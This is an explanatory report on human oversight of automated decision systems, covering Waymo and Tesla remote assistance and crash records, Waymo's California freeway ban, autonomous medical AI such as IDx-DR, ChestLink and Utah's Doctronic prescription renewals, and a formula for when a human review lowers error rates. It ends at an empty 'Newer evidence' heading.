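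HAIKU, an EU-funded research project, includes several proposed systems. One would help a single pilot startled by a sudden emergency, pointing out the most important instruments. Another would discuss with the crew where to divert when an airport closes, taking into account the remaining fuel, runway length and passengers' connections. The crew would stay in charge in both cases. A third would manage drone and air taxi traffic over a city, with a person intervening only when necessary.

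Air traffic controllers each look after a block of airspace called a sector, and supervisors split or merge sectors as traffic and staffing change. Mussi, Metelli and colleagues report in *Human-AI Interaction in Safety-Critical Network Infrastructures* that supervisors do this alone, gathering information from several platforms without an integrated tool to support the decision. They describe an AI system that would predict when sectors need to change and then either recommend a plan or carry it out automatically. Whether the system recommends or acts would affect the supervisor's authority more than how it makes its predictions. Unlike the crews in the Überlingen collision, a supervisor who received a recommendation well in advance would have time to reject it.

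Regulators are still writing the rules for such tools. In November 2025, EASA proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation, and its draft guidance of June 2026 also covers reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error. EASA suggests that a tool should be formally qualified if people rely on its output unchecked, but may not need to be if someone checks the output fully and independently.

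Learned systems make the first two conditions for machine priority harder to meet. Engineers can state in advance that TCAS issues an advisory 35 seconds before the closest approach, and test whether it does. The behaviour of a system trained on data is hard to specify in this way, as EASA points out, and may change with the quality of the data or the conditions of use. Some of that uncertainty is tolerable in an assistant that only suggests a new sector plan. A system that takes the controls from a pilot would need a trigger as predictable as the one in Auto GCAS, even if the software that flies the aircraft were trained on data.

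## Driverless taxis with remote human helpers

Waymo's taxis rely on learned software for the whole trip, and nobody on board can take the controls. Waymo, which is owned by Google's parent company, Alphabet, provides more than half a million rides a week (Sataua, 2026, *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*). Its cars are at Level 4, so they must bring themselves to safety when something goes wrong. They can also request remote assistance, in which people advise the car without steering it. People give the advice and the software makes the decision, which is the reverse of their roles in breast screening.

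Cameras, radar and laser sensors detect what is around the car. The software identifies other road users, predicts where they will go and plans a path, which it keeps revising as they move. It also uses a detailed map that Waymo makes before starting service in an area. The software runs entirely on the car's own computers, so the car can brake or swerve without waiting for a signal from anyone.

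### How a car gets advice

Ryan McNamara, Waymo's head of operations, described remote assistance in a letter to US Senator Edward Markey in February 2026. When the software meets an ambiguous situation, it sends a request for help, sometimes even if it could confidently carry on. The request goes to an available assistant whom Waymo has certified for that type of question. The assistant may only have to check whether the car is clean, or may suggest a path around an obstacle. The car stays in control while it waits, and in the vast majority of cases it resolves the problem before an answer arrives. If the assistant answers, the software checks the advice against current sensor data, then follows, delays or rejects it. The assistant moves on to the next request, which may come from a different car.

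In one of McNamara's examples, a remote assistant suggested a route, but the car waited because a cyclist was about to enter it. Once the road was clear, the car backed up to make room, the assistant suggested rejoining the road, and the car did so.

Waymo's remote assistants take seconds, on average, to answer a car's request for help. Most of that delay must be the time the assistant takes to respond, since a signal typically needs only 0.15 seconds to travel between a car and staff in the US, or 0.25 seconds for staff abroad. A car at 30 mph covers about 67 metres in five seconds, so an assistant could not help it avoid a collision, and Waymo does not expect them to.

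Waymo's assistants don't watch cars that are driving normally. This spares them the long, uneventful monitoring that Bainbridge thought people could not do well. But they first see each scene when the software requests help, and they will not catch a mistake that doesn't trigger a request.

### Seventy people for 3,000 cars

In February 2026, about 70 remote assistants were on duty at any time for a fleet of 3,000 cars, according to Waymo (2026). Roughly half work in the Philippines and the rest in Arizona and Michigan. Only a specialised US team deals with collisions and the police. That team also has a tool that comes close to remote driving. If a car has stopped in the lane next to the shoulder of a fast road, the team can move it onto the shoulder at 2 mph with the steering at a fixed angle. By February, Waymo had used this tool only in training.

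Seventy assistants could give the fleet a lot of help. The fleet drove about 4 million miles a week, or 340 miles an hour for each assistant on duty. If each request took 30 seconds (an invented figure), the assistants could answer one for about every three miles of driving.

The true rate may be far lower, but Waymo treats it as a trade secret. Senator Edward J. Markey's office reports in *Remote Back Seat Operators* that all seven companies he wrote to refused to disclose how often their staff help the cars. McNamara argues that the number of requests is not a useful measure because the cars resolve most of them alone. That objection is fair, but Markey also asked how often a person's answer changed what the car planned to do, and Waymo did not disclose that either.

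The same report describes a case that tests Waymo's claim that its cars can reject bad advice. The NTSB found that a Waymo car illegally passed a school bus that had its stop sign extended, after relying on incorrect information from a remote assistant. Markey's office asks whether a slow connection or the lack of a US driving licence contributed, but offers no evidence that either did. Waymo's staff in the Philippines need only a local licence.

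The car's power to reject advice probably works better when an assistant suggests a path than when one explains what a situation means. If a cyclist rides into the suggested path, the sensors can detect the cyclist. But when the software requests help because it can't interpret a situation, it has much less basis for rejecting a wrong answer. Markey's office says he plans a bill that would set standards for the location, qualifications and connection speed of remote staff. Those standards might not prevent an error like the one with the school bus, because a licensed driver sitting nearby could also make it.

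### Tesla lets staff take control

Tesla's robotaxi service has run in Austin, Texas, since June 2025, at first with an employee in the front passenger seat. The service is separate from the supervised Full Self-Driving that Tesla sells to drivers. In its March 2026 letter to Markey, Tesla says remote staff in Austin and Palo Alto respond only when the car or a rider requests help. They can advise the car, change its path, or move it a short distance forwards or backwards.

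Tesla's remote staff can also drive the car as a last resort. The car must be stationary or nearly so, its software must grant them access, and they cannot exceed 10 mph. Tesla says this lets staff move a badly placed car at once, without waiting for someone to reach it. A connection delay is more dangerous when staff are steering than when they are giving advice. Senator Markey's office cites research suggesting that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous. At 10 mph a car moves about 1.3 metres in that time, which could matter if a pedestrian is close. Tesla did not tell Markey how long its own delays are.

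Other companies rule out remote driving. Interiano (2026), in *Aurora's Responses to Request for Information*, says that staff cannot steer, brake or accelerate Aurora's driverless trucks. If nobody answers a truck's request, the truck is supposed to manoeuvre safely by itself, for example by pulling off the freeway.

Outsiders have little basis for comparing the safety of these arrangements, because Waymo is the only US robotaxi company that regularly publishes detailed mileage. Federal regulators opened an investigation into Tesla's newest robotaxi, the Cybercab, one day after its launch in Austin, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026).

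### Waymo's safety record

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver, mostly in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area and Los Angeles. Waymo estimates that they had 82% fewer crashes with any reported injury than human drivers would have had over the same distance, and 95% fewer with a serious injury or death. The 95% corresponds to about three such crashes, where human drivers would have had about 58. The reduction in injury crashes varies by type:

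| Type of crash with a reported injury | Expected with human drivers | Waymo | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicles meeting at an intersection | 404 | 15 | 96% |
| One vehicle running into the back of another | 169 | 88 | 48% |
| Pedestrian | 93 | 7 | 93% |
| Single vehicle | 72 | 2 | 97% |
| Vehicles colliding sideways | 68 | 12 | 82% |
| Cyclist | 65 | 9 | 86% |
| Secondary crash | 55 | 23 | 59% |
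| Motorcyclist | 43 | 8 | 82% |

Waymo counts every crash regardless of fault. This helps explain why the reduction is smallest for rear-end collisions, since even a carefully driven car can do little about an inattentive driver behind it.

To estimate crash rates for human drivers, Waymo starts with police reports and total mileage in the counties where it operates, excluding freeways. It gives more weight to the areas where its cars drive most, because crash rates differ within a city. It also raises the number of human injury crashes, because an estimated 32% are never reported to police, while Waymo has to report all of its own to NHTSA. Without that correction, the 82% reduction would be about 74%, but the 95% figure for serious injuries would not change.

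### An outside check

The insurer-funded Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) has checked the comparison by a different method. In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) read descriptions of 736 crashes between 2021 and 2024 involving Level 4 vehicles from several companies. They kept the 22% that they judged a reasonable person would or might have reported to the police. This removes trivial scrapes that human drivers rarely report.

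Waymo's driverless cars had 64 of these crashes in about 50 million miles, or 1.28 per million miles. Human drivers in the same areas had 4.06 per million miles, so Waymo's rate was 68% lower. Its rate of crashes with injuries was 81% lower, close to Waymo's own figure. Waymo's overall rate was higher only in Austin, by 3%, based on just two crashes. In 13 of the 15 front-to-back collisions between a Waymo and one other vehicle, the other vehicle was behind.

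The two methods agree, so Waymo's result is unlikely to come from a convenient definition of a crash. The IIHS study is still not fully independent because it relies on Waymo's mileage data, and judging a crash from a short description is subjective. The study also covers a much earlier and shorter period than Waymo's current figures.

### Objections to the comparison

Average human crash rates include drivers who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones. Teoh and colleagues point out that a crash rate below this average does not make a car "safe", and that one could instead compare the car with how well a person is able to drive. Waymo replies that it wants to measure the effect of replacing the driving that happens now, including drunk driving. It adds that nobody has good data on how many miles sober, attentive drivers cover. Waymo's answer makes sense for a city deciding whether to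 allow the taxis. A passenger who would otherwise ride with a sober professional driver might reasonably want the comparison that Teoh and colleagues describe.

Some of the reduction in injuries also comes from empty cars. In the IIHS study, 31 of the 64 Waymo cars that crashed had nobody inside, so there were fewer people to hurt. A city may count that as a benefit, unless the empty cars add traffic that causes other crashes, but it doesn't show that the software drives better. However, empty seats cannot explain the 93% reduction in injury crashes with pedestrians.

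Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at MIT, told Sataua that Waymo keeps changing its software and cars, so a total built up over years may be a poor measure of the version on the road today. The Los Angeles Times partly addresses this concern with its own analysis of federal data. It found that crashes involving Waymos in Los Angeles tripled in a year as the company added cars, but the crash rate per mile is falling. A falling average could still hide a new fault that appears only in unusual places.

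Reimer also says there are many people "behind the scenes". Waymo's safety record therefore reflects both the software and its remote staff, and outsiders cannot work out how the software would do alone without knowing how often the staff's answers matter. Both comparisons also use human crash rates that exclude freeways, so neither can show that Waymo is safer than human drivers there.

### Cruise, school buses and a power cut

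On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The Cruise car hit her and stopped, but its software misclassified the collision as a side impact and the car tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits three weeks later and accused the company of misrepresenting safety information. Cruise then stopped driverless operations across the US, and General Motors gave up on the robotaxi business in December 2024.

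Pulling over is the normal fallback for a Level 4 car, but here it probably injured someone further. McNamara writes that Waymo also designs its cars to pull over after they detect a collision, whether or not a person has confirmed it. That is sensible in most crashes, but dangerous if someone is trapped under the car and the software hasn't detected them.

Waymo's failures have mostly been less violent. In December 2025 it recalled about 3,000 vehicles after several passed school buses that had their red lights flashing and stop arms out, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*. In May 2026 it paused service in Georgia and Texas because its cars were entering flooded streets.

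When a power cut in San Francisco knocked out traffic lights on 20 December 2025, many Waymos stopped with their hazard lights flashing, some in the middle of intersections. *Az út közepén robbantak le a Waymo önvezető taxijai egy áramszünet miatt* (24.hu, 2025) reports Waymo's explanation that its cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but that some took longer than usual to assess the situation. Waymo later added that the cars had sent a surge of requests to confirm what they saw, more than staff could answer promptly.

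Requests from different cars normally arrive at different times, so a small staff can handle them. A power cut makes hundreds of cars send the same request at once. If 500 cars each needed 30 seconds from one of 70 assistants, the last car would wait more than three and a half minutes. The figures of 500 cars and 30 seconds are invented. A human taxi driver at a traffic light without power would have driven on when it was safe.

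### Off the freeway twice in one year

Waymo opened freeway rides to the public in November 2025 and paused them in May 2026 after cars drove into construction zones. One passenger, Elliot Slade, told CBS News that his car sped up among construction signs with police in the distance, and that he thought he and his fiancée were going to die. In June, Waymo recalled nearly 3,900 vehicles. Its recall report describes more than a dozen cases of cars entering closed work zones, according to *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* (Potter, 2026).

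According to Freedom Bunker's *Waymo Pulls Robotaxis Off Freeways Nationwide* (2026), the recall report attributed the problem to software that failed to recognise the zones or gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards. Waymo updated the software and started returning to freeways in late July.

On 5 November, three Waymos drove into a construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. The next day, another tried to pass highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic on Interstate 280. On 11 November, the California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred Waymo's driverless cars from all freeways in the state, calling their operation there an "imminent hazard to public safety". Waymo suspended freeway rides in its other markets the same day, but kept testing on freeways with specialists behind the wheel, according to Kelety (2026), in *Waymo suspends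 all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California*.

Waymo then issued two recalls, each covering its entire fleet of 4,488 vehicles. Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, reports that one concerns closed freeway lanes. Waymo's cars were involved in eight incidents with closed lanes between 1 October and 6 November, and in three more on 9 November, without a collision or injury. For now, the remedy is to keep the cars off freeways. The other concerns cars that do not stay stopped when a police officer signals by hand. At the end of November, Waymo was still working on a fix.

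Remote assistance was badly suited to preventing these incidents because a car that mistakes a closed lane for an open one won't request help, and nobody is watching it. Billy Riggs, a professor at the University of San Francisco, suggests that automated cars can identify everything on a road and still fail to understand the context, according to WFTV's *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on US freeways* (2026). Detecting cones and parked patrol cars is easier than recognizing that somebody has used them to close the road.

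### How both sets of figures can be true

Waymo's low injury rate and its trouble in construction zones are compatible because construction zones make up a tiny share of its driving. At February's pace, the fleet would have driven about 23 million miles between 1 October and 9 November. Waymo's average rate implies about 15 injury crashes over that distance, compared with about 87 for human drivers, which is a reduction of 82%. Suppose that each of the 11 closed-lane incidents had a one-in-ten chance of injuring someone. That would add about one injury crash, and the reduction would still be 81%. (The one-in-ten chance is invented, and the rates come from surface streets.)

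A one-in-ten chance of injury each time a car enters a closed lane would barely change the average, but it would be an appalling risk for the people working there. Waymo is right that nobody was hurt, but that is weak reassurance, because even at that risk, 11 incidents would pass without an injury about 31% of the time.

The DMV acted on the repeated failure. Federal recall rules likewise require a manufacturer to fix a dangerous defect even if its cars are safer than average overall. This makes sense because every Waymo runs much the same software, so a fault in one car is likely to recur in others until engineers correct it, and the correction after May had not worked. In addition, the people most at risk are road workers, who do not benefit when Waymo avoids a crash at an intersection across town.

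The restriction also leaves most of Waymo's service running. California suspended all of Cruise's driverless operations in 2023, but rules the DMV adopted in April 2026 allow narrower restrictions on a driverless fleet, according to Freedom Bunker. Waymo can therefore keep driving on surface streets, where its record is strong. Philip Koopman, an automated-vehicle safety expert, welcomed the ban as firmer than regulators' earlier actions, but noted that Waymo needs freeways to serve airports. To return to California's freeways, Waymo must show the DMV that its cars can detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards.

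The best argument against the ban is that people who can't take a Waymo on the freeway may ride with a human driver instead, who might be more dangerous. This objection would be serious on surface streets, but it is much weaker on freeways, where human drivers have fewer crashes per mile and nobody has shown that Waymo has even fewer.

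## Medical AI that decides without a clinician

Medical AI that works without a clinician is limited in which patients it may handle and what it may decide about them, much as driverless taxis are limited to mapped areas and approved conditions. In breast screening, AI only advised radiologists. In an American eye test, a European X-ray program and a prescription service in Utah, the software's decisions can take effect without a clinician approving them first.

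### An eye test without an eye doctor

Diabetes can damage the small blood vessels of the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye. This damage, called diabetic retinopathy, can cause blindness, which early treatment often prevents. Patients may notice nothing at first, so doctors recommend regular eye examinations, usually every year, but many patients miss them.

In April 2018, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorised IDx-DR, a retinopathy test that patients can have at an ordinary doctor's office. Its maker, now called Digital Diagnostics, later renamed it LumineticsCore. A staff member with a few hours of training takes two photographs of each retina. If the pictures are too poor, the software prompts the operator to retake them, and the operator may widen the patient's pupils with drops. The software then reports whether it has detected more than mild retinopathy.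 If it has, the patient should see an eye specialist, and if not, the patient should repeat the test in 12 months. If the pictures are still unusable, the software gives no diagnosis and the patient needs to see a specialist.

Michael Abràmoff, the ophthalmologist who founded the company, and his colleagues reported the main trial in *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system* (2018). They recruited 900 people with diabetes but no known retinopathy at ten primary care sites. Each had the AI test and a more thorough set of retinal images, which specialists at an independent reading centre graded without seeing the AI's result. For the 819 people with complete results, the two compared as follows:

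| | More than mild retinopathy | Mild or none | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI: positive | 173 | 65 | 238 |
| AI: negative | 25 | 556 | 581 |
| Total | 198 | 621 | 819 |

The test detected the disease in 87.4% of the people who had it (its sensitivity) and cleared 89.5% of those who didn't. Abràmoff and colleagues had deliberately recruited extra high-risk patients, and they report 87.2% and 90.7% after adjusting for this. Both figures exceeded the targets of 85% and 82.5%, but the confidence interval for sensitivity starts at 81.8%, so the true value could be a little below its target. About one in 23 people with a negative result had the disease, and they would have another chance of detection a year later if they came back.

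The best evidence on access comes from a randomised trial by Risa Wolf and colleagues, *Autonomous artificial intelligence increases screening and follow-up for diabetic retinopathy in youth* (2024). They offered 164 people aged 8 to 21 either the AI test at their diabetes clinic or a referral to an eye specialist. Within six months, everyone in the AI group had been screened, compared with 22% of those referred. A large gap is unsurprising because testing at the clinic saves patients a second trip, which is the reason for putting the test there. Of the 25 people with an abnormal result, 16 then saw a specialist and nine had not yet had the examination they needed.

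At Johns Hopkins, Alvin Liu and colleagues found that between 2019 and 2021, screening rates rose 7.6 percentage points more at clinics that adopted the AI than at those that did not. The clinics that adopted it were not chosen at random, so other differences may explain part of the gain. Both studies measured whether people were screened, not whether they kept their sight.

### X-rays that no radiologist reads

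ChestLink, made by the Lithuanian company Oxipit, received European approval in 2022 to report some chest X-rays without a radiologist. It checks each image for dozens of abnormalities and writes the final report if it is sufficiently confident that there are none. It sends every other image to a radiologist, including many normal ones. Oxipit's deployment plan starts with a test on a hospital's old images. Radiologists then check the program's reports for a period before it works alone.

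Requiring a program to be more confident before it clears an X-ray as normal lets fewer abnormal images through but leaves radiologists with more normal ones. In a study of 9,579 X-rays from primary care in Oulu, Finland, Keski-Filppula and colleagues (2022) found that the program correctly cleared 1,692 images, or 17.7% of the total. It sent nearly two-thirds of the normal images to radiologists but missed only nine images with significant findings. Four showed a slightly enlarged heart, four a slight increase in cloudiness of the lungs, and one a small amount of fluid around a lung.

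The share was much smaller in Danish hospitals, where more of the patients were ill. In *Autonomous Chest Radiograph Reporting Using AI* (2023), Louis Plesner and colleagues tested the program on X-rays from 1,529 patients. Only 429 of the X-rays were normal, and the program cleared 120 of those, or 7.8% of all the images. It also cleared ten abnormal images, including one with a critical finding. About one in 13 of the X-rays it cleared was therefore abnormal, compared with one in 189 in Finland.

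In the Danish study, the radiologists' original reports had identified 72% of the abnormal images, while the program flagged 99%. The comparison favors the program, because it also flagged 72% of the normal images, and a program that flagged every image would catch all the abnormal ones. The result does show that radiologists can miss abnormalities. Both studies used old images, so neither shows what happens to patients when a hospital relies on the program's reports.

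### Prescription renewals for four dollars

Utah's experiment is more ambitious because the software makes treatment decisions. The state can suspend some of its own rules to let companies test AI, and in January 2026 it announced an agreement with Doctronic, a New York telehealth company. The FDA has signalled that it does not plan to intervene, according to the Associated Press's *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026).

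The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) allows Doctronic to renew 192 drugs for 30, 60 or 90 days if a clinician has already prescribed them. Doctronic may not start a new drug, change a treatment plan or renew controlled substances. The 192 drugs include vitamin E and melatonin, but also the blood thinners apixaban and rivaroxaban, and flecainide, a drug for irregular heartbeats.

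A patient proves their identity and photographs the pill bottle or an old label. The software checks these details against Surescripts, a network that holds prescription records. It then asks whether the drug is working and about side effects, other medicines, allergies, recent illness and any blood tests the drug requires. If the answers fit the guidelines, it sends the renewal to a pharmacy, marked as coming from an AI. The fee is $4.

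The case goes to a Utah-licensed physician if Surescripts shows a different dose, the information conflicts, the guidelines do not cover the case, or the patient may have a complication. Patients can ask for a physician at any time, and pharmacists can refer a renewal back to a physician.

Under the agreement, physicians check every renewal for the first 250 patients before it reaches the pharmacy. For the next 1,000 patients they check renewals afterwards, and from then on they review 5% to 10% of renewals each month. *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah*, in Becker's Hospital Review, instead reports that the first stage covers 250 prescriptions in each class of medicine. The drug list has nine classes, so physicians would then check up to 2,250 renewals in advance, and these checks would last longer for rarely requested classes.

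### The medical board's objection

The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) learned of the agreement only after the service was live, and in April it asked the state to suspend the service immediately. The board argued that every refill requires a new assessment, and that patients who keep renewing without one may stay on outdated treatment for months or years.

The state refused. The Utah Division of Professional Licensing's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) points out that physicians were still approving every renewal and that patients must see a clinician at regular intervals. The physicians' approval answers the concern about what was happening in April, but not the concern about what happens once physicians stop checking renewals in advance.

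Some of the disagreement is about what data the software can access. Researchers writing in *JAMA Internal Medicine*, quoted in Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026), found no evidence in the public documents that it has access to laboratory results or physicians' notes. "Rules cannot escalate on data the system does not see," they write. Safe use of levothyroxine, a thyroid drug on the list, requires blood tests. The software includes questions about such tests, but a patient may not remember the result or know that it was abnormal.

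In May, Utah examined whether to require access to patients' health records. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) compares the advantages of access with the information clinicians routinely have when they renew a prescription. This comparison is fair because a doctor who approves a refill between appointments may also review little information.

### What the early results show

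In the first five months, the software recommended renewal in 72% of cases and passed the other 28% to a physician, according to TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*. Reviewing physicians agreed with 91% of the recommended renewals and wanted more information, such as a laboratory result, for the remaining 9%. They considered 31% of the referrals overcautious.

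Out of 1,000 requests, these rates would give about 655 renewals that the physician accepted and 65 for which the physician wanted more information. Those 65 matter because, in the final stage, most of them would go to the pharmacy without a physician's review. The physician would not have approved them on the same information, although wanting a laboratory result does not mean that the renewal would have harmed the patient.

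*Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, an update from the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, says that the state had received no reports of serious safety incidents after about three months. This is weak evidence that the system is safe without a physician, because physicians had authorised every renewal. The update also says that outside testers found possible weaknesses when users tried to manipulate the system, though the state thought harm to typical users was unlikely. The state acknowledged that it did not yet have robust evidence of benefit.

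Nonalgorithmic summarises later figures, covering January to September, that journalists obtained from the state. The AI completed fewer than 600 of 2,317 requests. In 13 of the renewals that physicians reviewed, two physicians disagreed with the AI and flagged a safety concern. The summary does not give the total number reviewed, so the rate of these disagreements cannot be calculated. Doctronic claims 97% agreement with physicians and no adverse events. Ten volunteer clinicians are now reviewing its results for the state.

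Doctronic had also told Utah that its treatment plans matched clinicians' in 99.2% of 500 cases. Those cases were urgent-care consultations, and the company's founders co-wrote the study. The result is little evidence of how well the AI would decide whether someone should stay on the same blood thinner for another 90 days.

Utah has since removed two drugs from Doctronic's list and approved a second renewal service, from August AI. The new agreement ranks drugs by risk and adds outside evaluation and better links to health records, according to Fox 13's *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators*. The state also lets another company's AI write new prescriptions, but only for eight acne creams and gels. A physician chosen by the medical board oversees the reviews, as HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor's Visit In One State*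 (2026) reports.

### Who answers for a mistake

The three systems have a similar structure:

| | LumineticsCore | ChestLink | Doctronic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question | Is there more than mild diabetic retinopathy? | Is this chest X-ray clearly normal? | Can this patient continue the same drug? |
| When it declines to decide | Unusable pictures | Any doubt that the image is normal | Conflicting information, possible complications, or a request for a physician |
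| Who takes over | Eye specialist | Radiologist | Physician licensed in Utah |
| Who answers for the software | Digital Diagnostics | Oxipit, as manufacturer | Doctronic, with limits in its terms of service |

Doctronic's question, "Can this patient continue the same drug?", is broader than it sounds. It covers about 190 drugs for conditions from constipation to heart failure, and the reasons to stop taking a drug differ from one drug to the next.

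Digital Diagnostics has gone furthest in accepting liability. It carries malpractice insurance and takes responsibility for its software's diagnosis when a clinic uses the test as intended. This fits the American Medical Association's view that developers of autonomous AI should be liable for its errors, because the doctor who orders the test has no chance to correct the result. A clinic would still be liable for ignoring a positive result.

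Oxipit's responsibility comes mainly from European law, which requires makers of medical devices to have enough financial cover for claims over defective products. A patient would still have to show that the product was defective, which may be hard when the maker openly says the program will miss a few abnormalities.

Doctronic has malpractice insurance that holds its AI to the same standard as a physician, according to Becker's Hospital Review. The company's agreement with Utah lets patients sue it. But the agreement also protects physicians from state discipline if their only role in the AI's renewals is to have their names on them, and it exempts the AI from the duty to keep medical records and give patients access to them. Doctronic's terms of service cap damages and require individual arbitration, Nonalgorithmic reports. An injured patient might therefore have a right to compensation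 but little evidence and no way to take the case to court. Michelle Mello, a health law scholar at Stanford, calls the contract murky on Doctronic's accountability, according to TechTarget.

### More care or less

Supporters of these systems argue that many patients would otherwise get no care. Doctronic's proposal says that all but five of Utah's counties have a shortage of primary care doctors in at least some areas. An executive at Intermountain Health expects up to 40% of today's providers to retire by 2035 (KPCW's *Utah's new agreements could bring AI to more healthcare processes* (2026)). In Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*, Doctronic co-founder Matt Pavelle attributes 125,000 preventable US deaths a year to patients not taking their medicines. But quicker renewals would not help much when people stop taking medicines because of side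 effects or cost, or because they forget.

Critics reply that clinicians often notice problems nobody asked about. The American College of Physicians warns that a refill request may be a chance to discover that a condition is getting worse. Daniel Aaron, a physician and legal scholar at the University of Utah, gives the example of a patient who mentions a headache or a rash during a renewal visit (Straight Arrow News' *Paging Dr. Algorithm*). The eye test has the same limitation, since it does not look for glaucoma or other eye diseases. When the FDA authorised the test, it said patients would still need a complete eye examination at 40, at 60 and whenever they had symptoms.

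There is good evidence that the eye test improves access to care, but none yet for Utah's renewals. ChestLink mostly saves radiologists' time, which helps patients only if the radiologists use that time to read other scans sooner. The critics' argument is stronger than their evidence. They can point to real gaps in what the software checks and to the 13 flagged renewals, but no study has counted the illnesses clinicians would have caught in the patients these systems handled alone.

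Whether a narrow test is an improvement depends on what it replaces. A test that looks for one disease helps someone who has skipped eye examinations for three years, but may leave someone worse off if it replaces a yearly visit to an ophthalmologist. Doctronic says that clinicians often renew prescriptions without contacting the patient, and if so, its questions may be more thorough than the usual practice. The board's members describe renewals as a proper reassessment. Both kinds of renewal surely happen, and Utah could find out which kind its patients are giving up by tracking whether they see a doctor less often after they start using the service.

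## Whether a human check makes decisions safer

Utah plans to let Doctronic's software renew most prescriptions without a physician's prior approval after the first stages of the experiment. Removing that check could put patients at risk, but it could also prevent some mistakes, because a physician who reviews the software's decisions can overrule correct decisions as well as wrong ones.

### The arithmetic of a check

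Suppose an AI system makes yes-or-no decisions and gets a share e of them wrong. A person reviews every decision, corrects a share c of the errors and wrongly reverses a share w of the correct outputs. Then:

final error rate = e × (1 − c) + (1 − e) × w

The first term is the errors that the reviewer misses, and the second is the errors that the reviewer adds. Here is the result for a reviewer who corrects 40% of the errors and reverses 3% of the correct outputs (all the numbers are illustrative):

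| Per 1,000 decisions | AI wrong 10% of the time | AI wrong 5% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Errors by the AI | 100 | 50 |
| Errors the reviewer corrects | 40 | 20 |
| Correct outputs the reviewer reverses | 27 | 28.5 |
| Errors at the end | 87 (8.7%) | 58.5 (5.85%) |

The same reviewer lowers the first system's error rate but raises the second's. In general, a check lowers the error rate only if c ÷ w is greater than (1 − e) ÷ e, where c is the share of the AI's errors that the reviewer corrects, w is the share of its correct decisions that the reviewer wrongly changes, and e is the AI's error rate. That threshold is 9 for an AI with a 10% error rate, 19 for one with 5% and 99 for one with 1%. This reviewer's ratio is about 13, so the check stops helping once the AI's error rate falls below about 7%.

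Both c and w depend on the system, although the formula treats them as fixed. The safety driver in Tempe had stopped watching a car that rarely failed, and nurses who receive many false sepsis alerts start to ignore them. Reviewers who see the AI's answer first may also lean towards it, as radiologists did when researchers showed them wrong scores.

Misses and false alarms rarely do equal harm, so a higher error rate can still be an improvement. Suppose the better AI's 50 errors are 10 misses and 40 false alarms. The reviewer corrects 40% of each, leaving 6 misses and 24 false alarms, but also wrongly reverses 28.5 correct "no" decisions, which become false alarms. The check therefore removes 4 misses and adds a net 12.5 false alarms. If a miss is an undetected cancer and a false alarm is a second appointment, most people would accept that exchange.

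To use the formula, an organisation has to find out who was right when the reviewer and the AI disagreed. Utah's figures on how often physicians agreed with Doctronic don't include this, so they can't be used to calculate c or w.

### People and AI against the better of the two

Many experiments have measured how well people and AI each perform alone and how well they perform together. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combines 370 results from 106 of these experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023. It expresses each result as Hedges' g, the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation. On a test with a standard deviation of 10 points, a g of −0.23 would mean scoring 2.3 points lower.

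On average, pairs of a person and an AI did worse than whichever of the two did better alone (95% confidence interval for the effect size g, −0.39 to −0.07). The pairs did clearly better than people alone, with a g of 0.64. So AI usually helped people, but someone who knew which of the two was stronger would on average have done better to rely on that one alone.

The average hides a large difference between two situations:

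| | Pair compared with the better of the two (g) | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| People were better than the AI | +0.46 | 0.28 to 0.66 |
| The AI was better than people | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |
| Tasks that involved choosing between options | −0.27 | −0.44 to −0.10 |
| Tasks that involved creating something | +0.19 | −0.09 to 0.48 |

One set of experiments in the review illustrates the first two rows. Both tasks used the same kind of interface and an AI that was right 73% of the time. People classifying pictures of birds were right 81% of the time alone and 90% with the AI. People looking for fake hotel reviews were right 55% of the time alone and 69% with the AI. That was 4 points below the AI's own score, because they rejected more of its correct answers than its wrong ones.

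Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI. They did not test this explanation, but it would account for both results. In the formula, a skilled reviewer has a high c and a low w.

In these findings, people working with an AI did worse than the AI alone, but not worse than people alone. People gained more from the AI's help when it was the stronger party than they did on average. In the illustrative table, too, the better AI leads to fewer errors with the reviewer in place (5.85% instead of 8.7%), and to fewer still without one. The findings therefore do not mean that a better AI makes the final decisions worse, which is roughly what *Humanwashing* (Wilson, Swana and colleagues, 2026) concludes when it states that improved models may lead to poorer outcomes.

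Where the law or a lack of trust rules out letting AI decide alone, a hospital should compare doctors who use AI with doctors working alone. If full automation is a real option, it should compare doctors who use AI with whichever performs better alone, the doctors or the AI. However, these experiments cover only tasks that people and AI could each do alone, and the participants were often students or paid online workers. In more than 95% of the systems, a person received the AI's output and made the final decision, so there is little evidence about other arrangements.

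### Newer evidence

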